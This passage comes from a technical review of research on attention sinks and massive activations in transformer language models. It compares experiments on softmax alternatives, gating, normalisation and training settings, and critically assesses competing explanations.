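### Getting rid of surplus attention

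Gu and colleagues argue that a sink works as a key bias. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key vectors are shorter than those of other tokens, but they point in much the same direction as most queries, so their attention scores are still high. Its value vectors are also short, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

The first token's meaning hardly matters. On texts of random tokens, Llama 3 8B still had a sink ratio of 91.23%. But when a text consisted of one repeated token, the ratio fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. These models add no position vectors at the input, so every copy of the token has the same hidden state. All the copies then have massive activations, and the attention spreads over them. GPT-2 XL adds position vectors, which distinguish the copies, and its ratio stayed at 62.28%.

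To test the key-bias account, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on five billion tokens. They gave each head the learned key and value that Sun and colleagues had used in GPT-2, and then varied the design:

| Addition to each head | Sink ratio, extra key | Sink ratio, first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
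| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only, outside the softmax | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

A learned key, even with a value of zero, was enough to move the sink off the first token and eliminate the massive activations. This complicates the earlier GPT-2 result, in which massive activations persisted with Miller's softmax and the model seemed to need a constant vector to add. The difference may be that a learned key can score high for one query and low for another, while Miller's invisible token scores 0 for every query, but the two experiments also used different architectures.

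Gu and colleagues also fixed the extra value vector at different norms. With one vector of norm 20, only 1.51% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 25.88% used the first token instead. The models used the extra key only when attending to it added little to the output.

The other part of the account is that softmax creates the surplus in the first place. Gu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without regard to the other scores. The sink ratio fell to 0.44% and the loss was 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, the ratio rose to 30.24%. This comparison isolates the requirement that weights sum to one from the exponential function in softmax. (For the version without that requirement, they rescaled the weights afterwards so that they could compute a sink ratio at all.)

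In models with one billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the sink ratio from 45.11% to 2.46% and left no massive activations. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to tell whether the sigmoid caused this difference or it arose by chance.

These experiments show what causes sinks more clearly than what sinks are for, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether sinks improve a model's performance. A model with more sinks isn't necessarily better. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink ratio from 18.18% to 41.08%, but it also increased the loss from 3.73 to 3.80.

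### Heads that are only sometimes needed

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied when a head has attention it doesn't need. They built an artificial task in which, after most characters, the next one follows the letter-pair frequencies in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character instead repeats the one just before that "t", "e" or space, so "h" and then "t" are followed by another "h".

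A transformer with one layer and one head learned the task almost perfectly. The head was active at the three trigger characters, where it attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else it was dormant and attended to the marker at the start of the text, which had the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues disabled the attention block, the model could no longer copy but predicted letter pairs as well as before. When they disabled only the feed-forward block, it could no longer predict letter pairs but still copied fairly well.

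Guo and colleagues also derived how a dormant head could develop an attention sink during training. At most characters, anything the head adds makes the prediction worse, but its attention has to go to some token. The token with the shortest value vector does the least harm, so training raises that token's attention score. Once the token receives most of the attention, its value vector becomes the main source of harm, so training shortens the vector further, which makes the token an even better place for the attention.

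The process slows down but doesn't stop. If the marker's score is $s$, the other tokens' share of attention is roughly proportional to $e^{-s}$. The harm they do is roughly proportional to the square of that share, so the gradient shrinks as $e^{-2s}$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto e^{-2s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{constant}$$

Ten times as much training then raises the score by only about 1.15. The derivation holds the marker's value vector constant. If the value vector can change along with the score, the equations also allow a stable solution without a large score, so the derivation explains how a sink can grow but doesn't prove that one must.

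The public training checkpoints of OLMo 7B show much of the same pattern. In layer 24, attention to the first token and the full stop rose above 90% early in training, and the value vectors of these tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive.

They also found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code. Setting its output to zero clearly worsened predictions on code but barely affected those on Wikipedia. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar head in Gemma 7B, which attends to the opening marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

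Both heads are good evidence that some heads switch, but the researchers chose them because their conditions are easy to interpret, so the two heads don't show how many sinks arise this way. The researchers tested the training interventions only on the artificial task. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, removed the sinks there. In a three-layer model, training with SGD instead of Adam removed the large values in the residual stream but left the sinks in place.

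### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks benefit the model as a whole by slowing the mixing of tokens. Attention averages over tokens, so applying it repeatedly tends to make them more alike. If each layer moves every token 10% of the way towards the average, the differences between tokens shrink to about 3% of their original size after 32 layers, and to about two millionths after 126. If a sink with a zero value vector takes 80% of the attention, each layer moves the tokens only 2% of the way, and nearly 8% of the difference survives 126 layers. Real models also have feed-forward blocks that can separate tokens again, but the example shows why depth could matter.

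To measure this mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. They derive an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial \mathbf{v}_j^{(L)}}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar{a}_{j,k_{L-1}}^{(L)}\cdots\,\bar{a}_{k_1,i}^{(1)}$$

A path is a chain of tokens along which the change can travel, one step per layer. Each $\bar{a}$ adds up the attention weights of all heads for that step, plus a term for the residual connection when a token passes the change to itself. $C$ caps how much a single layer can amplify the change. Attention that goes to the sink is missing from the other paths, which lowers the overall limit. The actual effect can be smaller than this limit, and the derivation ignores how a changed token alters the attention weights.

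To test this directly, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. When they left out the opening marker, the change spread much further and attention became more even. This fits the account, but removing the marker may do more than remove a sink. Owen and colleagues had found that Gemma 2 9B predicts text much worse without its marker, and a badly disrupted model could be more sensitive to changes for other reasons.

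The account also predicts more sinks in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, varying only the context length, the number of tokens a model can process at once. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and much more common at greater lengths, while validation losses were similar. The surplus account could also explain this result, because a larger share of the tokens in a longer text may be irrelevant to any one head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also studied context length in 2026.

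They compared Llama 3.1 models of three sizes, counting a head only if it gave the first token at least 80% of its attention on average.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The ratio rises as predicted, but the larger models are also wider and have more heads per layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. Using their lower threshold, Gu and colleagues had found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families, Pythia.

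Barbero and colleagues also varied the opening marker in training. One model, trained with the marker always in first position, had a sink ratio of 90.84%. Without the marker in the test prompts, the ratio dropped to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). A model trained without a fixed marker learned to use whichever token came first as its sink, with a ratio of 65.15% on ordinary text and a loss of 2.70.

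In another pair of models, tokens could attend only within their own document. The model without an opening marker had a sink ratio of 28.23% and the model with a fixed marker had 90.56%, yet both had a loss of 2.67. If sinks on the first token were vital for keeping tokens distinct, the model with the lower sink ratio should have performed worse. However, models this small may not be deep enough to show the effect.

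### Compression in the middle layers

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* connects sinks to another oddity. If the hidden states of a text form a matrix with one row per token, its singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of their squared shares is low when a few directions dominate:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

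In many language models, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* attributes both this drop and the sinks to massive activations. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. For example, let the first token have length 1,000 and 99 others have length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900, so one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total, however the other 99 tokens are arranged.

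The proof is sound, but the word "compression" overstates what it shows. One enormous row is enough to produce low entropy, even if the other tokens are as varied as before. RMSNorm also rescales each token separately, so the long vector doesn't shrink the others before they enter the next block.

An intervention in Llama 3 8B gives better evidence about sinks. When researchers removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the opening marker, the marker's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink ratio fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, which develop massive activations in several stages, the entropy recovered fully only when the researchers removed all of them.

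Across six models, changes in the length of the marker's vector from layer to layer correlated strongly with changes in entropy (−0.9) and less strongly with changes in the sink ratio (0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.25). Llama 3 8B was an outlier that weakened the correlation, because its marker's vector is very long in almost all layers.

The paper uses these results to divide a model's layers into three phases. Tokens exchange information broadly in roughly the first 20% of layers. Sinks then limit this exchange until about 85% of the way through, and many heads in the last layers attend to specific nearby tokens. Classifiers trained on hidden states perform best between 25% and 75% of the depth, which fits the idea that the middle layers hold a summary useful for classification. But this is a correlation, and no experiment shows that the sinks or the massive activations cause the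 better performance.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. Softmax can create surplus attention, a head can have more of it on some texts than on others, and placing it on a token with a short value vector also reduces mixing. The middle layers may be where most heads have little to do. The accounts conflict when they claim that sinks or massive activations are necessary.

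Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for effective learning from long contexts. If so, a model without sinks should do worse on long texts. If sinks are only an awkward way to switch off an attention head, a model with a simpler way to switch it off should perform at least as well. If massive activations produce sinks in general, a model without those activations should have no sinks.

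*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that softmax transformers need attention sinks for tasks that depend on a trigger, which resemble the artificial task of Guo and colleagues. Such a proof would not cover models that compute attention without softmax.

None of the accounts fully explains sinks that form away from the start of the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes such sinks in some models. They involve several tokens and appear fundamentally different from those at the opening marker. Training after the initial stage strengthens their effects. The paper does not establish why they form or whether they affect performance.

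### Gated attention

Giving heads another way to do nothing tests these predictions directly. Bondarenko and colleagues had already used gates to prevent outliers in small models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested gates on a much larger scale. They compared more than 30 variants of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. They also tested models with 1.7 billion parameters, all of which are active for each token.

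In the best design, the gate multiplies the head's output just before the final matrix of the attention block:

$$\mathbf{o}_i' = \mathbf{o}_i \odot \sigma(\mathbf{W}_g\,\mathbf{h}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the normalised vector of the attending token, $\mathbf{W}_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Each gate value lies between 0 and 1, and across the trained model they averaged 0.116, so the gates were mostly close to shut.

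The table shows the 15-billion-parameter models after 400 billion training tokens. "Largest activation" is the largest value in the hidden states, averaged over layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Head output, one gate per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
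| Head output, one gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Head output, same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Head output, gates ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Head output, gates between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |
| Value vectors, one gate per coordinate | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |

These results fit the active-dormant account well. The sink nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate, the gate could close almost completely, and its value depended on the token that was attending. A gate on the value vectors shrinks a token's contribution by the same amount for every later token, so it can't switch a head off for one token and leave it on for the next.

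The version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters. Four extra experts added 400 million but reduced perplexity only to 5.964, so the gain from gating doesn't come from a larger model.

The improvement doesn't come mainly from the missing sinks either. When all heads shared the same gates, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention, but the model achieved about 85% of the best design's improvement in perplexity. Gates that could never fall below 0.5 left the sink almost intact and still achieved nearly half of that improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. In an ordinary head, the value and output matrices follow one another directly, so they amount to a single linear map. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions.

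Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappeared from the model with gated value vectors while its sinks remained, and conclude that sinks don't require massive activations. The model's largest activation was about an eighth of the usual size, though at 125 it was still above 100. The attention on the first token also fell by more than a third, so the two do seem to be related. The intervention in Llama 3 8B shows that a trained model's sinks can depend on massive activations, but a model trained with a different design can evidently form sinks with far smaller activations, as Owen and colleagues had also found.

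Gating also made training more stable. When a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on one trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.008, training failed without gates. The gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078, better than the 7.363 an ungated model reached at a lower learning rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit training.

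### Long texts without a sink

Qiu and colleagues tested long-context performance with two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with gates and one without, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They trained both further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended the context limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model encodes positions. The table gives the models' scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks.

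| Text length | Standard | Gated | Standard, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the models were almost equal at 32,000 tokens. The gated model didn't suffer from its lack of sinks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. But the result doesn't refute the idea that models need to limit mixing. The gated model may limit it with its gates, since a nearly closed gate also stops a head from passing on information. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure this, but repeating the Gemma experiment on the gated model, by changing one word and following the effect, would help to settle it.

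After the extension, the gated model performed much better than the standard model. The paper suggests that the standard model relies on sinks to regulate its attention, and that the sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes the position encoding. It offers no rigorous explanation, and it compares only one pair of models. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from removing the sinks and how much from the other effects of gating.

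Qiu and colleagues released their sink-free models, which they describe as the first of their kind.

### The learned bias in gpt-oss

gpt-oss makes a smaller change, replacing Miller's extra 1 with one learned number per head. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 query heads each, so this adds only 2,304 of its 116.8 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the purpose is to let a head give no attention to any token.

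The change is closely related to a gate. If $Z_i = \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$ is the ordinary softmax denominator and $b$ is the learned number, the head's output becomes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,\mathbf{v}_j}{Z_i + e^{b}} = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{b}}\;\mathbf{o}_i = \sigma(\log Z_i - b)\;\mathbf{o}_i$$

where $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the output of ordinary softmax attention. The learned number therefore acts as a gate on the whole head, and the gate depends on the attending token. Unlike the gates of Qiu and colleagues, it has no weights of its own that read the token's vector. It can close only if the scores of all visible tokens are low compared with $b$, so the same scores have to determine both where the head attends and how much it adds.

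The design may be particularly useful in gpt-oss because half of its layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens. In these layers, most tokens of a long text can't attend to the first token and so can't use it as a sink, but the learned number is available at every position. Gu and colleagues had found that when the first token is outside a token's window, the earliest token inside the window doesn't usually become a sink instead.

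The model card doesn't compare either model with a version that lacks the learned number, so it doesn't show whether the number improved accuracy, stability or usable context length. The smaller model still has some sinks, so a head that can attend to nothing may still use one. In the gated models, sinks nearly disappeared only with certain kinds of gate.

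## 2026: how the weights produce massive activations

Most language models have neither gates nor a learned number in the softmax denominator, so their heads still rely on a sink. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that Llama 2 7B starts to attend to the first token directly after an early layer gives it massive activations. They also showed that the model needs these values only as constants, but didn't explain how the layer's weights produce them. In March 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues followed the first token through seven Llama and Qwen models, from its embedding to the last layer, then trained their own models to see which steps matter. Three other accounts from 2026 overlap with theirs and partly contradict it.

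### From embedding to massive activation

The first token can attend only to itself, so each head passes on that token's own value vector. For the first token, an attention block therefore computes

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{attn}}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \Big(\sum_{m}\mathbf{W}_O^{(m)}\mathbf{W}_V^{(m)}\Big)\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the token's normalised vector, and $\mathbf{W}_V^{(m)}$ and $\mathbf{W}_O^{(m)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $m$. The sum in brackets is the same for every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this fixed map turns the first token's vector towards one particular direction, the trigger direction, to which an early feed-forward block responds very strongly.

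If so, almost any token should develop massive activations when it comes first. The researchers tested every item in the vocabularies of seven models in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations, and the lowest share in any of the models was 98.40%. The same tokens rarely developed them later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values. The same lack of training produces glitch tokens. First position is therefore not quite enough, because the fixed map takes trained embeddings to the trigger direction but can send an untrained one somewhere else.

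Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations differently from the first token. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned scale of an early RMSNorm, so their vectors are unusually long after normalisation. In several heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. Its situation is then much the same as the first token's, and the same fixed map applies.

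The next step is the amplification. Let $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ be row $i$ of the feed-forward block's gate and up matrices, and let $w_{ki}$ be an entry of its down matrix. Coordinate $k$ of the block's output is

$$y_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})$$

In Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its input only a little for tokens that develop massive activations. Leaving it out gives a product of two dot products with the same vector, so the output is quadratic in $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$:

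$$y_k \approx \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top\mathbf{S}_k\tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \mathbf{S}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_{ki}\,(\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{u}_i^\top + \mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{g}_i^\top)$$

A symmetric matrix such as $\mathbf{S}_k$ stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, each by its own factor, called an eigenvalue. For the few coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the unit vector in its direction, then

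$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2(\mathbf{s},\tilde{\mathbf{h}})$$

because RMSNorm gives $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. (The learned scale can be absorbed into the weight matrices.) The last line of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* instead reads $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos$, without the square. This looks like a slip, since it doesn't follow from the line before it.

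The square makes the block very selective. For a random vector, $\cos^2$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. With 4,096 coordinates, a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the trigger direction produces $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. The affected coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together. The ratio between coordinates $k$ and $l$ is $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ for any token.

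These large eigenvalues come from a few neurons, which are the entries in the wide middle layer of the feed-forward block. For these neurons, $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ point in nearly the same direction, so the two projections are large together. An unusually large $w_{ki}$ also connects each neuron to the affected coordinate. This fits the super weights that Yu and colleagues had found in the down matrix.

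The values then stay in the residual stream. Blocks in the middle of the network typically add 100 to 1,000 times less at these coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the values by adding others of about the same size with the opposite sign. In the table, odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
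|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

### A nearly constant key

RMSNorm turns these large values into a nearly constant input for the attention blocks. In the earlier example from Llama 2 7B, the two largest values were about 55 and −33 after normalization, and an ordinary value was 0.004. A second token with the same two large values but the opposite sign in every other coordinate would have a cosine similarity of 0.99996 with the first. In the same model, the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before the amplifying block and are almost parallel after it.

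This example leaves out the learned scale. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, measured the first token's vector in Llama 2 7B after the full RMSNorm. The largest coordinate was 1.26, and the average magnitude of the coordinates was 0.0048. The scale evidently shrinks the large coordinate a great deal, though it is still about 260 times the average. The small coordinates make up at least 5% of the vector's squared length, compared with 0.002% in the example, so a little of the token's own content may survive.

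The key of such a token is therefore close to a combination of a few rows of the head's key matrix, and in practice it varies along only one or two dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that a head forms a sink if its queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. They illustrate this with two-dimensional t-SNE maps of one head that forms a sink and one that doesn't, but t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably.

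Better support comes from models trained with different head sizes, since a small head has less room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. In models with 32 heads, 46.0% of heads had a sink when each head had 128 dimensions, but only 4.1% did when each had 8. With total width held constant, the figure was 11.0% for 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52.1% for 16 heads of 256. The models with very small heads also predicted text somewhat worse, so lack of room may not be the only reason they had fewer sinks.

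### Training models with one and not the other

These models were all variants of a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters, trained from scratch. The paper reports training on 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings, 5,000 steps of two million tokens, come to 10 billion. The sink ratio here is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The table shows the main results.

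| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but input RMSNorm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates that depend on the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
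| Gates that ignore the input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

An extra RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, so it prevents huge values. With queries and keys normalised, the largest activation was 92, below the usual threshold for a massive activation, but the model had nearly as many sinks as before. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations. Dynamic Tanh, which Owen and colleagues had also tried, gave more sinks than the baseline. The model still attended to the first token but must have marked it in some other way, which the paper doesn't identify.

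The last three models show the reverse, with activations up to ten times the usual size but few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues produced them by computing the training loss only at late positions, so the models never had to predict a token from a short text. Each phenomenon can therefore occur largely without the other, so neither can be just a by-product of the other. Gating alone couldn't have shown this because it suppresses both. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also found that gating suppresses both in Pythia 410M, where it lowered the largest activation from 17,536 to 378.

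The long-context result is weaker evidence than the normalisation result. The sink ratio was measured on texts of 64 tokens, and these models received no training signal at such early positions. They might have more sinks in the long texts they were trained on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models learn sinks mainly to ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough. Varying the length of the longest training texts adds little support for this. When the loss included short texts, the sink ratio was between 42.1% and 46.3% whether the longest texts had 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. Barbero and colleagues had found far fewer sinks in models with short contexts, but their models were much smaller and they counted only heads with much stronger sinks.

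Other variants show that the quadratic amplifier isn't essential either. With ordinary two-matrix feed-forward blocks, the largest activation was 3,369 and the sink ratio was 69.3%. With a single linear map in place of each feed-forward block, the largest activation was still 688, and in a model made only of attention blocks it was 637. A linear map can't square its input, so in these last two models the values build up over several layers. The amplifier does explain why the values appear so suddenly and become so large in models like Llama.

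The training settings affected sinks and massive activations differently. Doubling the number of training tokens raised the sink ratio to 63.3% but roughly halved the largest activation, to 1,848. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. A higher sink ratio did not always mean a better model, though the paper calls the ratio a good indicator of how well training is going. Keeping the learning rate high until the end raised the ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7, and Gu and colleagues had also seen more sinks in a worse model.

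Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that either phenomenon can be suppressed without hurting performance. But they measured performance only by perplexity, and Owen and colleagues had trained a model whose validation score didn't reveal its weakness in common-sense reasoning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also seem to have trained each variant only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

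### Creating a sink at another position

Li and colleagues also start from the fact that the first token attends only to itself, but they emphasise its statistical consequences. The first token's output keeps the full variance of its value vector, while later tokens average the value vectors of several tokens. If a token attends equally to $n$ tokens whose value vectors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$. On texts of random tokens in Llama 2 7B, the variation was much larger at the first position and fell sharply after it.

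To test whether isolation causes the sink, they changed the attention mask so that the token at position 10 could attend only to itself. This made the token a new attention sink in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The result is good evidence that a sink depends on what a token can attend to rather than on its absolute position. It is consistent with both the fixed linear map and the variance account.

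In a second experiment, they left the mask alone and moved the token's attention output $\mathbf{o}$ further from the average output $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

$$\mathbf{o}' = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \lambda\,(\mathbf{o} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

As $\lambda$ increased, the token at position 10 attracted more attention until it became a dominant sink. As a control, Li and colleagues simply multiplied the output by $\lambda$, which did not produce a sink. They conclude that the variance matters rather than the length of the vector.

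The control shows that length alone isn't enough to create a sink, and it is also evidence against variance as the cause. Both versions multiply the variance across texts by $\lambda^2$, but only one creates a sink. They differ by $(\lambda - 1)\boldsymbol{\mu}$, a multiple of the average output, so the vector's direction seems to decide the outcome, as expected if the next feed-forward block responds to a trigger direction. A model processing one text also has no access to the variance across many texts, only to the current vector.

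The rest of their account closely matches that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. In the second layer of Llama 2 7B, the first token strongly activates neuron 7890, whose gate and up weights are exceptionally large. Most of the neuron's output weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the one to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates at which the model has massive activations. The account also covers texts made of one repeated token, where Gu and colleagues had found massive activations at every copy. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector back, so the model treats every copy like the first token.

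Li and colleagues then trained models with 152 million parameters in which an extra RMSNorm rescales each head's output before the output matrix. This greatly reduced the attention on the first token. The average validation loss over four random seeds fell from 2.781 to 2.742, a drop several times the variation between runs. The ratio of the first token's largest value to its average value fell from 83 to 34. The extra RMSNorm also puts a non-linear operation between the value and output matrices. Qiu and colleagues had credited such an operation with part of the benefit of gating, so the lower loss may not come from the weaker sinks. Li and colleagues didn't test the design in larger models.

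### Is one layer responsible?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single layer in each of ten models. In Qwen3 4B, it is layer 7 whether the text is a question, mathematics or ordinary prose, and at lengths from about ten to more than 1,000 tokens.

Their explanation gives a larger role to the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. Without a learned scale, RMSNorm would give all tokens vectors of the same length. But in layer 7, the first token's vector comes out much longer than the others because its largest values are at coordinates with large learned scales. The feed-forward block then amplifies it much more. This shows where part of the amplification comes from, and it is consistent with the quadratic amplifier, whose derivation absorbs the scale into the weights.

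Shi and colleagues removed the RMSNorm and the feed-forward block separately to test each one's role. Without the RMSNorm, massive activations still appeared and lasted but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers and then faded. The second result counts against the claim that massive activations arise only in this layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found two blocks that add the massive activations in Qwen2.5 7B.

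Shi and colleagues did not explain why large values appeared again in the last two layers. These values may be part of the cancellation, because a block must output a value in the thousands to cancel one of that size. In Qwen3 8B, the cancelling blocks are in the last two layers.

Shi and colleagues also argue that attention sinks result from massive activations and not from softmax. The models with changed normalisation contradict the claim about massive activations, and Gu and colleagues' experiments with sigmoid attention contradict the claim about softmax. Even in Qwen3 4B, Shi and colleagues observed a sink in the attention block of layer 7 itself, which comes before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations.

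They then tried to make the first token's vector less rigid with WeMask, a method that sets the coordinates with the largest learned scales to zero before attention. Masking 10% of the coordinates in a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.43% to 64.91%. The choice of coordinates matters, since masking random ones lowered the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 80.30% to 56.02%, and masking those with the largest activations lowered it to 49.24%, about the level of guessing. But the improvement is small, and the same method without further training slightly lowered all five scores of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

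### A single gating coordinate

The quadratic formula relies on SiLU leaving its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this for first tokens in six models by measuring the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths between the vectors before and after SiLU. Both would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Gating coordinate | Direction |
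|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | + |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | + |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | + |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | − |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | − |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | − |

By their reading, the assumption is approximately true only of Llama 2 7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had worked it out in detail for that model and had said that the details differ in others. The test also covers all neurons in the block, but only a few of them contribute to the coordinates that have massive activations, so a low similarity doesn't show how badly the formula fails there.

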